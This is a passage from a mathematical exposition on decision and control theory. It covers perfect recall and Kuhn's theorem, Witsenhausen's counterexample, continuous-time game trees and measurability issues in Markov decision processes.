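Perfect recall matters when players randomise. A player with a mixed policy may use one random draw to coordinate all her agents, whereas under a behavioural policy each agent uses only his own information and his own random draw.

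Suppose a player's two agents each choose left or right, and an opponent names a side without seeing their choices. The player receives 1 if her agents choose the same side and the opponent names the other, and 0 otherwise. With a mixed policy, she can toss one fair coin to decide which side both agents choose. She then receives 1 with probability 1/2, whichever side the opponent names.

If her second agent doesn't know what the first one did, no behavioural policy can match the 1/2. If the first agent chooses left with probability p and the second with probability q, she receives on average pq when the opponent names right and (1 − p)(1 − q) when the opponent names left. The smaller of these is at most 1/4. If the second agent does know what the first one did, the first can toss the coin and the second can repeat the choice, which restores the 1/2.

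Kuhn's theorem generalises this example. If a player has perfect recall, then each of her mixed policies has a behavioural policy that gives the same probability distribution over outcomes, whatever the other players' policies and the probabilities of the states. Kuhn proved this in 1953 for finite trees. The version in product form allows infinite sets of actions and orders that vary between outcomes, under some measurability conditions, but the player must have finitely many agents.

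The converse also holds under mild conditions. If one of her agents can't distinguish two outcomes that differ in what her earlier agents knew or did, then for some probabilities and some policies of the others, she has a mixed policy that no behavioural policy can reproduce.

We construct the behavioural policy by giving each agent the conditional probabilities of the mixed one. Suppose a mixed policy plays left then left with probability 0.3, left then right with probability 0.2, and right then right with probability 0.5. The first agent chooses left with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The second agent chooses left with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 if the first chose left, and always chooses right if the first chose right.

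We can then calculate the expected utility one decision at a time. Let the three courses of play have utilities 10, 0 and 4. After left, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and after right it is 4. Before the first decision, the expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, the same as the direct average 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.

The saving grows quickly with the number of decisions. A player who makes ten yes-or-no decisions and remembers all her earlier ones can face 1,023 situations. A behavioural policy needs one probability for each, while a general mixed policy is a probability distribution over 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies. Without perfect recall, behavioural policies may not be able to replace mixed ones, and further problems arise if a player, like the absent-minded driver, can't tell which of his decisions he is facing.

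### Linear problems with Gaussian noise

The best-known use of partial nesting is in problems where all random quantities are jointly Gaussian, the observations are linear, and the agents share a quadratic cost to minimise. If such a problem is static, affine policies are optimal, meaning that each action is a linear function of the agent's observations plus a constant. An agent's best reply to affine policies is also affine, and this leads to an affine profile that is person-by-person optimal. Because the expected cost is convex in the policies, no other profile can do better. The shop lacks this convexity, so its two agents can get stuck at 5.4.

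Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that affine policies are also optimal if the information is partially nested. Their proof turns the problem into a static one. Suppose agent 2 observes y² = ω² + u¹, where ω² is a random disturbance and u¹ is agent 1's action. Under partial nesting, agent 2 also knows agent 1's observation, so he can use agent 1's policy to work out u¹ and subtract it from y². He then has the same information as if he had observed ω² directly, and agent 1's action does not affect ω².

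### Witsenhausen's counterexample

If agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 observed, he can't do this subtraction. In 1968, Witsenhausen gave an example with only two decisions in which affine policies are not optimal. It proceeds as follows:

1. Nature draws a starting position x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Agent 1 sees x exactly and moves it by u¹, so the new position is x₁ = x + u¹.
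3. Agent 2 observes y = x₁ + w, where w is independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Agent 2 chooses u² as an estimate of x₁.

The cost is k²(u¹)² + (x₁ − u²)². The first term penalizes agent 1 for moving x, and the second penalizes both agents for error in agent 2's estimate of x₁. The information is nonclassical because agent 1's action affects y but agent 2 doesn't know x. If agent 2 knew x, he could work out x₁ exactly, and the agents could reduce the cost to zero by leaving x unchanged.

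Every pair of measurable policies has a well-defined expected cost. The solution map is u¹ = γ¹(x) and u² = γ²(x + γ¹(x) + w), and the cost is never negative, so the expected cost exists, though it may be infinite. The problem is hard only because nobody knows which pair of policies minimizes it.

Researchers usually study the case σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If agent 1 moves x to zero, the expected cost is k²σ² = 1. It is also 1 if agent 1 does nothing and agent 2 uses y as the estimate. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) gives the cost of any pair of linear policies x₁ = ax and u² = by as

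k²σ²(a − 1)² + σ²a²(1 − b)² + b²

For a given a, the best b is a²σ²/(1 + a²σ²). With t = aσ, the cost is 0.04(t − 5)² + t²/(1 + t²). It has two equally low minima, at t = (5 ± √21)/2, or a ≈ 0.958 and a ≈ 0.042. Agent 1 either hardly moves x or moves it almost to zero. Both policies cost exactly 0.96, although *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2014) lists 0.961852 for the best affine solution.

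Witsenhausen's policy moves every positive x to 5 and every negative x to −5. The two positions are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so agent 2 can almost always tell which one he is observing. His best estimate is 5 tanh(5y), which is close to 5 or −5 for most values of y. *Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012) reports a cost of 0.40423088 for the movement and 0.00002232 for the estimate. The total, 0.40425320, is less than half the cost of the best linear policy.

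Even two points can do better than this. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust give the costs of moving x to a or −a, for any a, in *Optimal Gaussian Strategies for Vector-valued Witsenhausen Counterexample with Non-causal State Estimator*. With a = 4, agent 1 moves x less far on average, and the total cost falls to about 0.365, although the estimates become slightly worse.

Later researchers used more points, which reduces the distance agent 1 has to move x but makes the positions harder to tell apart.

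| Policy for agent 1 | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Best linear policy | 0.96 |
| Two positions, 5 and −5 | 0.404253 |
| Four positions | 0.190 |
| Five slightly sloped steps | 0.1701 |
| Seven slightly sloped steps | 0.1670790 |
| Eight slightly sloped steps | 0.16692462 |

In 2014, *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* listed the last figure as the best result to date. That figure comes from the 2012 paper on iterative coding, whose best seven-step policy has a cost only 0.00000093 higher. A search in the 2026 paper on linear optimality found no cost below 0.17356729. Zhao and colleagues describe the optimal policy and its cost as open problems.

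For some parameters, nonlinear policies don't help noticeably. For σ = 1 and k = 1, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* finds a negligible difference in cost between its computed policies and affine ones, and attributes it to numerical error.

### Making the observations independent of the actions

Witsenhausen also showed how to convert many dynamic problems into static ones without changing the expected cost of any profile. This static reduction draws each observation from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the actions, then reweights the costs to compensate.

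In the shop with the hidden report, suppose a fair coin determines whether the seller sees "large" or "small", regardless of what the buyer orders. We multiply the utility by 2 if the coin matches the order and by 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that the buyer orders a large stock only in strong demand, and the seller sets a high price if he sees "large" and a low price if he sees "small". The coin matches the order half the time, so strong demand contributes 0.4 × ½ × 2 × 10 = 4 and weak demand contributes 0.6 × ½ × 2 × 4 = 2.4, for a total of 6.4, as before.

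In general, the method requires a reference distribution Q for each observation y and a density f such that, for every measurable set S of possible observations,

P(y ∈ S | earlier events) = ∫ₛ f(y, earlier events) Q(dy)

The earlier events include the state, the earlier observations and the earlier actions. Q must be the same whatever these events are, so only f may depend on them. We then draw y from Q and multiply the cost by f. Such a Q always exists if the set of possible observations is countable.

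In the Gaussian counterexample, Q is the standard normal distribution and the factor is exp(x₁y − x₁²/2). Agent 2 now observes noise that is independent of x and agent 1's action, and the cost depends directly on y.

The condition fails if agent 2 observes a continuous x₁ without noise. Given x₁, the observation equals x₁ with probability 1, so Q would have to give positive probability to each of the uncountably many possible positions, which no probability distribution can do.

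A static reduction rarely makes the best policy easier to find. The factor f generally removes the quadratic form that made affine policies optimal. Mahajan and colleagues consider the reduction of little practical use because little is known about solving other kinds of static problems. The reduction is more useful for proving that a best policy exists.

### Whether a best policy exists

Yüksel proves that a team has an optimal profile if three conditions hold. The reduction must make all observations independent of one another and of the part of the state that affects the cost. The reweighted cost must be continuous in the actions. The team must also be able to do just as well without policies whose actions tend to run off to infinity. The Gaussian counterexample meets all three conditions, so it has an optimal pair of policies, although nobody has found one. A team with an optimal profile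 also has one that is deterministic, so its members don't need to randomise, unlike the player who has to outguess an opponent.

Yüksel also describes a version of the counterexample, which he credits to Tamer Başar, that has no optimal policy. The starting position x and the noise w are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. If agent 1 does not change x, agent 2 observes 2, 0 or −2. An observation of 0 occurs half the time and is equally likely whether x is 1 or −1. Agent 2's best estimate is then 0, which is off by 1, so the expected cost is 1/2.

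Suppose agent 1 moves x slightly away from zero, to 1 + ε or −1 − ε. Agent 2 then observes 2 + ε or ε in the first case and −ε or −2 − ε in the second, so he always knows the position exactly. The only cost is k²ε², which is 0.0004 when k = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. This cost approaches zero as ε shrinks but never reaches it, because at ε = 0 both positions can produce the observation 0, and the cost jumps to 1/2.

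The static reduction isn't available here. Agent 1 can choose any position on a continuum, and for each one the observation has only two possible values, so no single Q works for all positions.

Yüksel has an existence theorem for nested information that doesn't need the reduction. It applies if the first agent observes the part of the state that affects the cost, the actions and observations come from compact sets (closed and bounded, for real numbers), and the cost and the distributions of the observations satisfy mild continuity conditions. Nesting alone doesn't guarantee a best policy. A single agent's information is trivially nested, but if he receives whatever number below 1 he names, he has no best policy. In Başar's example, telling agent 2 the value of x is enough for a best policy to exist, because agent 1 can then leave x alone, agent 2 knows the position, and the cost is exactly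 zero.

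## Game trees, infinite play and continuous time

When finitely many agents decide, as in the problems so far, a fixed order of decisions guarantees that every policy profile has exactly one outcome in each state. With infinitely many agents, the closed-loop equations can have no solution or infinitely many, even if the order is fixed and no agent observes a later action.

In continuous time, a policy may not determine an outcome even if it selects one branch at every node of a game tree. To reach an outcome, we would have to follow the selected branches one step after another, but in continuous time there is no next moment to step to.

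### Infinite play in separate steps

Suppose a person chooses 0 or 1 every day forever. The tree has no endpoints, so in each state of nature an outcome is a whole branch, an infinite sequence of actions. *Discrete Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2016) studies trees of this kind, in which every decision lies finitely many steps from the root although play may never end.

A policy profile still determines exactly one branch. We can compute the actions day by day from day 1, reaching any given day after finitely many steps. The resulting sequence satisfies every closed-loop equation. No other sequence does, because on the first day it differed from this one, the two would share the same history, so the policy would prescribe the same action in both.

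However, the modeller has to count the infinite branches as outcomes. Suppose a player can stop or continue at each of the stages 1, 2, 3, …, and the outcome is the stage at which she stops. The policy "always continue" then has no outcome. *Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) completes such a tree by adding an outcome ∞ for never stopping. This outcome needs its own utility, which may differ greatly from the utility of stopping late.

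### Two rules for one person

Now let a person act or not act at every real time t > 0. Each of two simple rules tells him what to do in every situation:

- **Act once:** at each t > 0, act if and only if you have not acted at any earlier positive time.
- **Keep going:** at each t > 0, act if and only if you have acted at some earlier positive time.

The act-once rule, under which an agent acts at a time t > 0 if and only if he has not acted before t, has no outcome. If he never acts, he breaks the rule at time 1, when he should have acted. If he acts at some time t, the rule requires that he has not acted before t. But then he had not acted before t/2 either, so he should have acted at t/2.

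The keep-going rule allows a continuum of outcomes. He follows it if he never acts. If he does act, let u be the greatest lower bound of the times at which he acts. He must act at every time after u, because he has already acted by then, and must not act at u or earlier, because he has not yet acted. So for every u ≥ 0, he satisfies the rule by doing nothing up to and including u and acting at every later time. Suppose he receives 1/(1 + u) for starting after time u and 0 for never starting. The rule is then compatible with every utility from 0 to 1, and there are no probabilities with which to average them.

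If he decides once a day instead, both rules have exactly one outcome. Under the act-once rule he acts on day 1 and never again, and under the keep-going rule he never acts. In continuous time the act-once rule requires him to act at the first positive time, which doesn't exist. Under the keep-going rule he can justify each action by an earlier one, because there need not be a first action that lacks a justification.

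If he can act at time 0, the act-once rule works, because he acts then and never again. But the rule "do nothing at time 0, and after that act if and only if you have not acted yet" still fails, because there is no first moment after time 0.

The problem doesn't require a continuum of times. *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games* (Kamada and Rao, 2023) gives an example in which agents can act only at the times 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and do so if nobody has acted before. If they first act at 1/m, they should already have acted at 1/(m + 1). The times 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, followed by time 1, don't cause this problem. No time comes immediately before 1, but every time except the last has a next one.

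Time is well-ordered if every non-empty set of moments has an earliest member. In well-ordered time, every policy profile has exactly one outcome in each state, by the same reasoning as for days. Two different outcomes would have an earliest difference, but their histories would agree before it, so the policies would choose the same action at that point. An outcome exists because, if we couldn't compute some action, there would be an earliest one we couldn't compute. We would know all the actions before it, and the policy would determine it from those.

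A modeller could instead keep continuous time and discard the awkward outcomes. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, considers allowing only right-continuous paths, on which whatever a person does at a given moment continues for at least a short time. The keep-going rule then has a single outcome, in which he never acts. But the harmless instruction "act at time 0 and at no later time" now has no outcome.

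### Nodes as sets of outcomes

A diagram of nodes and connecting lines can't represent continuous time, because each line leads from one moment to the next, and in continuous time there is no next moment. In *Trees and Decisions*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2003) also object that an abstract graph isn't a domain for decision theory, which evaluates functions from states to consequences. They therefore start from the outcomes and define each node as the set of outcomes still possible there.

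A node in a game tree can be defined as the set of outcomes still possible at that point. If someone first picks left or right, and after left also picks up or down, the outcomes are left-up, left-down and right. The root is the set of all three, and the node after left is {left-up, left-down}. Each choice shrinks the set. This definition also works in continuous time, where an outcome is a function that gives an action for every moment. The node at time t is the set of all such functions that agree with the history before t.

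An outcome is compatible with a policy profile if no choice along the way discards it. At every node that contains the outcome, the choice that the profile prescribes must contain it too. This condition plays the part of the closed-loop equations. In *Trees and Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger ask for three things:

1. Every outcome is compatible with some policy profile.
2. Every policy profile has a compatible outcome.
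3. No policy profile has more than one.

The first requirement holds in every game that satisfies their general definition of an extensive form. Whether the other two hold depends on the tree. Differential games, in which players act continuously, have complete rules, because it is clear at every moment who can do what. But the published version, *Trees and extensive forms* (2008), concludes that they do not meet the requirement of unique outcomes.

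The paper also requires an outcome after every history, including histories that the profile would never produce, because a player evaluating a deviation has to know what would follow it.

### What breaks without each condition

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's *Extensive Forms* (2016) shows that the second and third requirements hold if and only if the tree is weakly up-discrete, coherent and regular, with each condition excluding a different failure.

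Weak up-discreteness means that after every decision, each way of continuing has a first new node. Suppose a player can stop at any time from 0 to 1, and the outcome is her stopping time. The node at time t is the interval [t, 1]. Stopping selects t, and continuing leaves all the later times. Suppose her policy is to continue at time 0 and stop at every later time. Continuing at time 0 rules out outcome 0, and stopping at time w/2 rules out every outcome w > 0. The policy therefore leaves no outcome, which is possible because continuing at time 0 doesn't lead to a first new node.

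Coherence concerns what happens after infinitely many steps. If a history has no last node and play isn't over, at least one continuation must have a first node. *Trees and Extensive Forms* has an example called "Hole in the Middle", in which the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1. As long as the player continues, she passes through the intervals [0, 1], [1/8, 7/8], [1/6, 5/6] and so on, which shrink towards [1/4, 3/4]. After that, there are three ways to go on:

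- on the left, she passes through …, [1/4, 5/12], [1/4, 3/8] and finally 1/4;
- on the right, she passes through the mirror images of these intervals and finally reaches 3/4;
- in the middle, only the outcome 1/2 remains.

The list on the left has no first interval, because each interval has a larger one before it. The same is true of the list on the right.

Now suppose the outcome 1/2 is removed, and her policy is to continue through all the shrinking intervals, but to stop at the end nearest the middle in every interval on the left or right. She can't end at 3/8, because she would already have stopped at 5/12. She can't end at 5/12 either, because she would have stopped at 7/16 before that, and so on. The same reasoning excludes every outcome on the left and right, so the policy has no outcome.

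If we put 1/2 back, the tree is coherent and this policy leads to 1/2. But the policy of always continuing is now compatible with 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. It doesn't determine whether she goes left, middle or right, because the tree has no node [1/4, 3/4] where she could choose. Regularity excludes such cases by requiring the nodes before any given node to converge to a single node. This holds whenever the given node has an immediate predecessor.

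Rapsch notes that the three conditions together amount to regularity plus a stronger form of up-discreteness, under which every branch is well-ordered. According to *Extensive Forms*, the conditions admit almost all the models in the literature. *Large extensive form games* (2013), by the same authors, singles out the trees in which every decision after the first has an immediate predecessor. A decision at time 1 that follows decisions at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on has no immediate predecessor, but its outcome is still unique.

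### Drawing a tree from a forest

In Kuhn's trees, chance is a player called nature who moves at certain nodes. If a share price fluctuates at every moment, nature would have to move at every moment, which brings back the problems of continuous time. Rapsch avoids this by having nature move only once, before anybody decides. He represents the problem as a forest with one tree for each state of nature, and nature's move selects the tree in which the agents act. Each state includes the entire course of the share price, so nature doesn't have to generate it step by step.

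The agents may still learn about the state gradually. Rapsch links corresponding decisions in different trees and gives each linked group a σ-field of events that the agent can know when deciding. For example, an agent who has seen the share price up to noon can base his action on those prices but not on later ones.

Rapsch proves that such a problem is well-posed, meaning that every policy profile yields a unique outcome after every history, if and only if each tree in the forest is well-posed on its own. Adding chance therefore can't cause or fix a failure of uniqueness. To define expected utility, he also requires that the outcome vary measurably with the state and that the gains or the losses have a finite average.

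### When time must be well-ordered

In many models an outcome is a state of nature together with a path that gives the actions at each time. Rapsch proves a theorem about problems of this form:

- If time is well-ordered, the problem is well-posed.
- If the problem is well-posed, and for every time there is some state and some history in which somebody still has a decision to make, then time is well-ordered.

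The extra condition in the second part matters because a stretch of time in which nobody can decide anything need not be well-ordered. For example, a shop may set its prices only on Mondays while its stock changes continuously. The theorem also assumes that every complete plan of action counts as a policy, so it doesn't apply to models that allow only some plans.

Rapsch discusses one construction that the theorem doesn't cover. After every action, the players must choose a positive length of time, however short, during which they will do nothing. Every policy profile has exactly one outcome, even though time ranges over all the real numbers. But during a pause, time passes without narrowing the set of possible outcomes, which can't happen in the theorem's models. Rapsch doubts whether a game with compulsory pauses describes interaction in continuous time at all.

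### Allowing only some policies

Economists who want to keep continuous time often restrict which policies are allowed. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as discrete time with an infinitely fine grid. They admit only policies whose outcomes converge as the grid gets finer, and define the continuous-time outcome as the limit. They also show that for any perfect equilibrium of the continuous game (one that remains an equilibrium after every history), every sufficiently fine grid has an approximate equilibrium close to it.

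This approach restricts how often people can act and what they can respond to. Kamada and Rao explain that the number of moves must stay below a fixed bound, even after somebody has deviated. This excludes the keep-going rule, because a single action would commit the person to acting at every later moment. It also excludes some reasonable behaviour, such as harvesting a forest whenever the trees have grown enough, if their growth is random and nobody can say in advance how many harvests there will be. A policy also can't distinguish between histories in which the same actions occur at very slightly different times.

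Bergin and MacLeod introduced another restriction, called inertia, in 1993. It requires that after every history there is a short interval in which the agent doesn't change his action. He then can't sell at the moment a random price reaches his target, because the price may reach it within any interval, however short. If the length of the interval may depend on the future course of the price, he can sell at that moment, but his behaviour need not be measurable.

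Kamada and Rao propose two other restrictions. Together, these are weaker than Simon and Stinchcombe's but neither weaker nor stronger than inertia. Traceability requires that, if the other agents make no further moves, at least one course of play is consistent with the agent's policy. The act-once rule fails this condition. Frictionality requires that the agent moves only finitely many times in any finite period, in every course of play consistent with its policy. This excludes the keep-going rule. If every agent's policy satisfies both conditions, then with probability 1 exactly one course of play is consistent with all the policies. The model covers separate moves, such as harvesting or entering a market, but not continuous adjustment.

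Measurability needs a further condition, because a policy that responds to another agent's non-measurable behaviour may itself produce non-measurable behaviour. For example, if you repeat your opponent's first move one minute later, and the time of that move isn't measurable, the time of yours isn't either. Kamada and Rao call a policy quantitative if the agent's behaviour is measurable whatever the opponents do, and calculable if it is measurable whenever the opponents use quantitative policies. Repeating the move is calculable but not quantitative. They prove that everybody's behaviour is measurable if everybody uses a calculable policy.

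Another approach is to allow all policies and assign some low utility to non-measurable behaviour, but the probabilities don't determine that utility, and players could exploit it. If it is low enough, they can threaten to respond to any deviation with non-measurable behaviour. Kamada and Rao show that, under some conditions, such threats can support arbitrary behaviour as an equilibrium.

### Delays and one-sided reactions

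Limiting the number of moves makes no sense in a differential game, such as a pursuit in which both sides steer continuously, so theorists use non-anticipative strategies instead. Such a strategy assigns a path of the player's actions to each complete path of the opponent's actions, and the player's actions up to any time depend only on the opponent's actions up to that time. This permits an immediate reaction, so two non-anticipative strategies can fail to determine an outcome when played against each other, just as the strategies of two agents who see each other's action can.

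A common remedy is to give only one side a non-anticipative strategy, while the other commits to a path of actions. Every such pairing of strategy and path has an outcome, but the side that reacts has an advantage. Theorists therefore calculate two values, one with each side reacting, and say that the game has a value only if the two are equal.

A reaction delay treats both sides alike. If everybody sees only what happened at least 0.1 seconds ago, the actions in the first 0.1 seconds depend on no earlier actions. They determine the actions in the next 0.1 seconds, and so on, so play proceeds in steps even though continuous time has no next moment. With this delay, a person who follows the act-once rule acts throughout the first 0.1 seconds, because he can't yet see that he has acted, and then never acts again. Under the keep-going rule, he never acts. However, the delay prevents anyone from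 reacting immediately, and the outcome may depend on its length.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, use the same argument for a controller that processes its measurements with a delay. They show, interval by interval, that the choice of control law doesn't affect how much information the measurements contain.

### What a limit can lose

A game in continuous time can also be interpreted as the limit of games on finer and finer time grids. With steps of length 1/n, a person following the act-once rule acts at time 1/n. As n grows, this time approaches 0, when he isn't allowed to act. Under the keep-going rule he never acts on any grid, so the limit selects that outcome from the continuum of outcomes.

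The limit may also lose the order of events. In an example of Rapsch's, Alice and Bob are active at time 0. Alice stops after one step of the grid, and Bob sees this and stops one step later. With steps of a thousandth of a second, Alice stops at 0.001 seconds and Bob at 0.002. As the steps become shorter, both paths converge to the same limit, in which each is active at time 0 and inactive at every later time. The limit doesn't show that Alice stopped first or that Bob reacted to her. If stopping first is worth 10 to Alice and stopping together is worth nothing, her utility is 10 on every grid, but the limit path doesn't determine her utility.

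Rapsch's stochastic process forms keep the order by extending time vertically. Each real time t has a well-ordered column of instants (t, 0), (t, 1), (t, 2) and so on, and all the instants in one column come before those in any later column. Alice is then active only at (0, 0), and Bob at (0, 0) and (0, 1). Rapsch calls this way of taking the limit "tilting convergence" because reactions that crowd together on the horizontal time axis end up one above the other.

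The columns help with a well-known problem about two firms that could enter the same market. Suppose a firm that enters alone gains 3, a firm that stays out gets 0, and each loses 3 if they enter at the same instant. On a grid, let each firm enter with probability 1/2 at every step until at least one has entered. At each step, both enter with probability 1/4, exactly one enters with probability 1/2, and neither enters with probability 1/4, in which case they go on to the next step. Overall, the chances that both enter, that only the first does and that only the second does are 1/3 each, so each firm's expected utility is ⅓ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 − ⅓ × 3 = 0. Neither can do better, because entering for certain gives ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 0 and staying out also gives 0.

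As the grid becomes finer, all these steps converge to a single moment, and ordinary continuous time cannot represent a sequence of steps within one moment. In a column, they can take place one after another at the same real time, with the same probabilities. Rapsch uses this to obtain the equilibrium in which both firms behave alike, with one policy profile for the whole game.

Stochastic process forms use random processes on the extended time axis as outcomes, without a game tree. Rapsch first has to define measurability on that axis.

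### A feedback loop that needs noise

Control engineers meet the problem of the keep-going rule in feedback loops, where a controller's output affects the measurements to which it responds. Georgiou and Lindquist discuss a system whose position x changes by

dx = u dt + dw

where u is the control and w is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random noise. The controller observes x and sets u = min{|x|^(2/3), 1}. (The paper prints "max", but its argument requires the minimum, since the solution without noise would otherwise be unique.)

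The system starts at x = 0. Without noise, it obeys dx/dt = |x|^(2/3) as long as x is at most 1. It can stay at 0 forever, or stay there until any time c and then follow x = ((t − c)/3)³, whose rate of change is ((t − c)/3)², as the equation requires. At time 3, x can therefore have any value from 0 to 1. As under the keep-going rule, the system moves only if it has already moved, and nothing determines when it starts. With noise, random disturbances push x away from 0 at once, and the equation has exactly one solution with probability 1.

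The noise-free path has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the expected cost of this control law. Georgiou and Lindquist still exclude the law because they want a feedback loop to turn every possible input signal, not just almost every one, into exactly one output signal, as a physical device does. This stricter requirement lets them extend a classical result to noise with sudden jumps. The result allows engineers to design state estimation and control separately. However, the requirement also excludes some control laws that have a well-defined expected cost, and Georgiou and Lindquist admit that it is often difficult to verify.

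They also require the output at each time to depend only on the input up to that time, which uniqueness doesn't guarantee. Suppose a loop adds its input z₀ to its own current output and to its output one second ago:

z(t) = z₀(t) + z(t) + z(t − 1)

The two z(t) terms cancel, which leaves z(t − 1) = −z₀(t), or z(t) = −z₀(t + 1). If the input is zero for the first second, this is the equation's only solution. Each part of the loop uses only present and past signals, but the output of the whole loop would depend on the input one second later. As in the example of the three people round the table, there is a unique outcome that nobody can produce step by step.

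## Markov decision processes: from a policy to a value

Time is discrete in a Markov decision process, so each policy leads to exactly one outcome in each state of nature. It is harder to ensure that the outcome is a measurable function of the state of nature and that an infinite series of rewards has an expected value.

### States, actions and transitions

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* describes the finite version. Once a day we observe the state s of a system and choose an action a. We receive an income r(s, a), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability q(s′ | s, a). A unit of income n days from now is worth βⁿ today, where β is a discount factor with 0 ≤ β < 1.

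The state of the system changes from day to day and depends on our actions, unlike the state of nature ω, which nobody influences. The word "policy" also has a wider meaning here, because it covers every day's decision. Each day's decision counts as a separate agent, so such a policy is a whole policy profile. It may use the entire history, or it may be stationary, meaning that it uses only the current state of the system.

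For example, a machine is either good or worn, and its owner discounts by 0.8 a day.

| Condition today | Action | Income | Condition tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 14 | good or worn, with probability 1/2 each |
| worn | run | 5 | worn |
| worn | repair | 0 | good |

Tomorrow's condition depends only on today's condition, today's action and chance, so we can write xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ, aₙ, wₙ), where xₙ is the condition on day n, aₙ is the action and wₙ is a coin toss that matters only if the machine is good. The state of nature then consists of the first condition and all the coin tosses. No action depends on itself or on a later action, so we can compute the outcome day by day, as in infinite game trees with separate steps.

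### One probability law over infinite histories

Most authors work directly with the transition probabilities, using Markov kernels, instead of listing the coin tosses. A Markov kernel from X to Y gives a probability distribution on Y for every point of X, and the probability of each event in Y must vary measurably with that point. The transition rule q is a kernel from state-action pairs to states. A policy supplies another kernel each day, from the history so far to the actions. If the policy doesn't randomise, this kernel gives probability 1 to a single action.

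Suppose the machine starts out good and the owner repairs it whenever it is worn. Over the first three days, the sequence good–good–good has probability 1/4, good–good–worn 1/4, and good–worn–good 1/2. Adding a fourth day splits good–good–good into two sequences, whose probabilities of 1/8 each add up to the original 1/4.

This doesn't yet give the probability of an event such as "the machine never wears out", which no finite number of days can confirm. We can't get it by adding up the probabilities of single infinite histories either, because each of them has probability 0. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem closes the gap. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, proves it in a form that a computer can check:

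1. Start with a distribution for the first state. Apply the kernels one after another, which gives a distribution over histories of n days for every n.
2. These distributions agree with each other, as in the machine example. Every event about finitely many days therefore has one definite probability.
3. To extend these probabilities to all other events, we need to exclude a leak at infinity. Take a shrinking sequence of events, each about finitely many days, whose probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. We have to show that at least one infinite history belongs to all of them.
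4. The average over the possible next states of each event's conditional probability is at least ε. These conditional probabilities only fall along the sequence, so their limit also averages at least ε. Some next state therefore keeps all of them at ε or more. Choose it, and repeat the argument for the following day. The infinite history built in this way belongs to every event in the sequence.
5. A standard extension theorem now gives a probability measure on infinite histories, and there is only one that agrees with the finite distributions.

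The theorem requires only the kernels and no further assumptions about the spaces. In the machine example, it gives the event "never wears out" probability 0, because the probability of n good days in a row approaches 0 as n grows.

The probability law now depends on the policy, whereas before, P was the same for all policies. The two setups differ only in how they represent the randomness. Yüksel uses the standard result that, in well-behaved spaces, we can replace a kernel with a function of the earlier events and an independent random variable, as we did with the coin.

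### If the policy isn't measurable

Step 1 of the proof averages one kernel over the results of the previous one, and that average may not exist if the policy isn't measurable. Bertsekas and Shreve discuss this problem in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming* with a two-stage example, in which a random new state follows the first action and the cost depends on that state and a second action. If there are only countably many possible new states, the expected cost is a sum, and any policy works. The problem can arise when there is a continuum of possible states, because the expected cost is then an integral.

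In an earlier example, offers were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a responder accepted those in a set A with no well-defined length. Suppose accepting costs 1 and rejecting costs −1, and choose A so that every measurable set containing it has length 1 and every measurable set inside it has length 0. The probability of accepting could then be any number from 0 to 1, so the expected cost could be any number from −1 to 1.

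We could still try to assign an expected cost by using an outer integral, which integrates the lowest measurable function that is nowhere below the original. Here that function equals 1 almost everywhere, so the expected cost is 1. But we could equally well take the outer integrals of the positive and negative parts separately and subtract the second from the first, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Bertsekas and Shreve warn that two natural definitions of the outer integral can disagree in this way.

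### Why the best policies may need a larger class

Borel measurable policies avoid this problem, and they all have values when rewards are bounded and discounted. But David Blackwell showed in 1965 that they may not be enough for optimisation. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) presents a version of his example in which states and actions are numbers from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 if the pair (s, a) lies in a Borel set B and 0 otherwise. The best immediate reward is then 1 in exactly those states where some action puts the pair in B. These states form the projection of B onto the state space, which need not be a Borel set.

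If there is an earlier decision, we have to average this best reward over tomorrow's possible states. As in Yüksel's dynamic program, universal measurability ensures that the average exists.

The policies raise a similar difficulty. Bertsekas and Shreve compare what different classes of policies can achieve when costs are bounded below:

- For any probability distribution over starting states, some Borel policy comes within ε of the best cost, except on a set of starting states with probability 0. A different distribution may require a different policy.
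- Some universally measurable policy comes within ε of the best cost from every starting state.
- From one fixed starting state, Borel policies do as well as universally measurable ones.

If the permitted actions depend on the state, there may be no Borel policy, even if the permitted state-action pairs form a Borel set. Yu (2022) makes this point in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control* and notes that her model, by contrast, always has at least one universally measurable policy.

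These difficulties don't arise in most applied work. They are absent in countable spaces, and also when the set of actions is compact, the reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous (it can jump up at a point but not down), and the transition probabilities vary continuously. Light notes that under these latter conditions a Borel measurable choice attains the best value.

Sudderth, in *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, drops the measurability requirement. He requires probabilities to add up only over finite lists of events, which allows him to extend them to every subset. Every plan then has a value if the rewards are bounded and discounted. The extension usually isn't unique, but the best achievable value is the same as in the measurable problem, so non-measurable plans don't improve on it. Without discounting, some of the usual limit theorems fail.

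### Valuing rewards that never end

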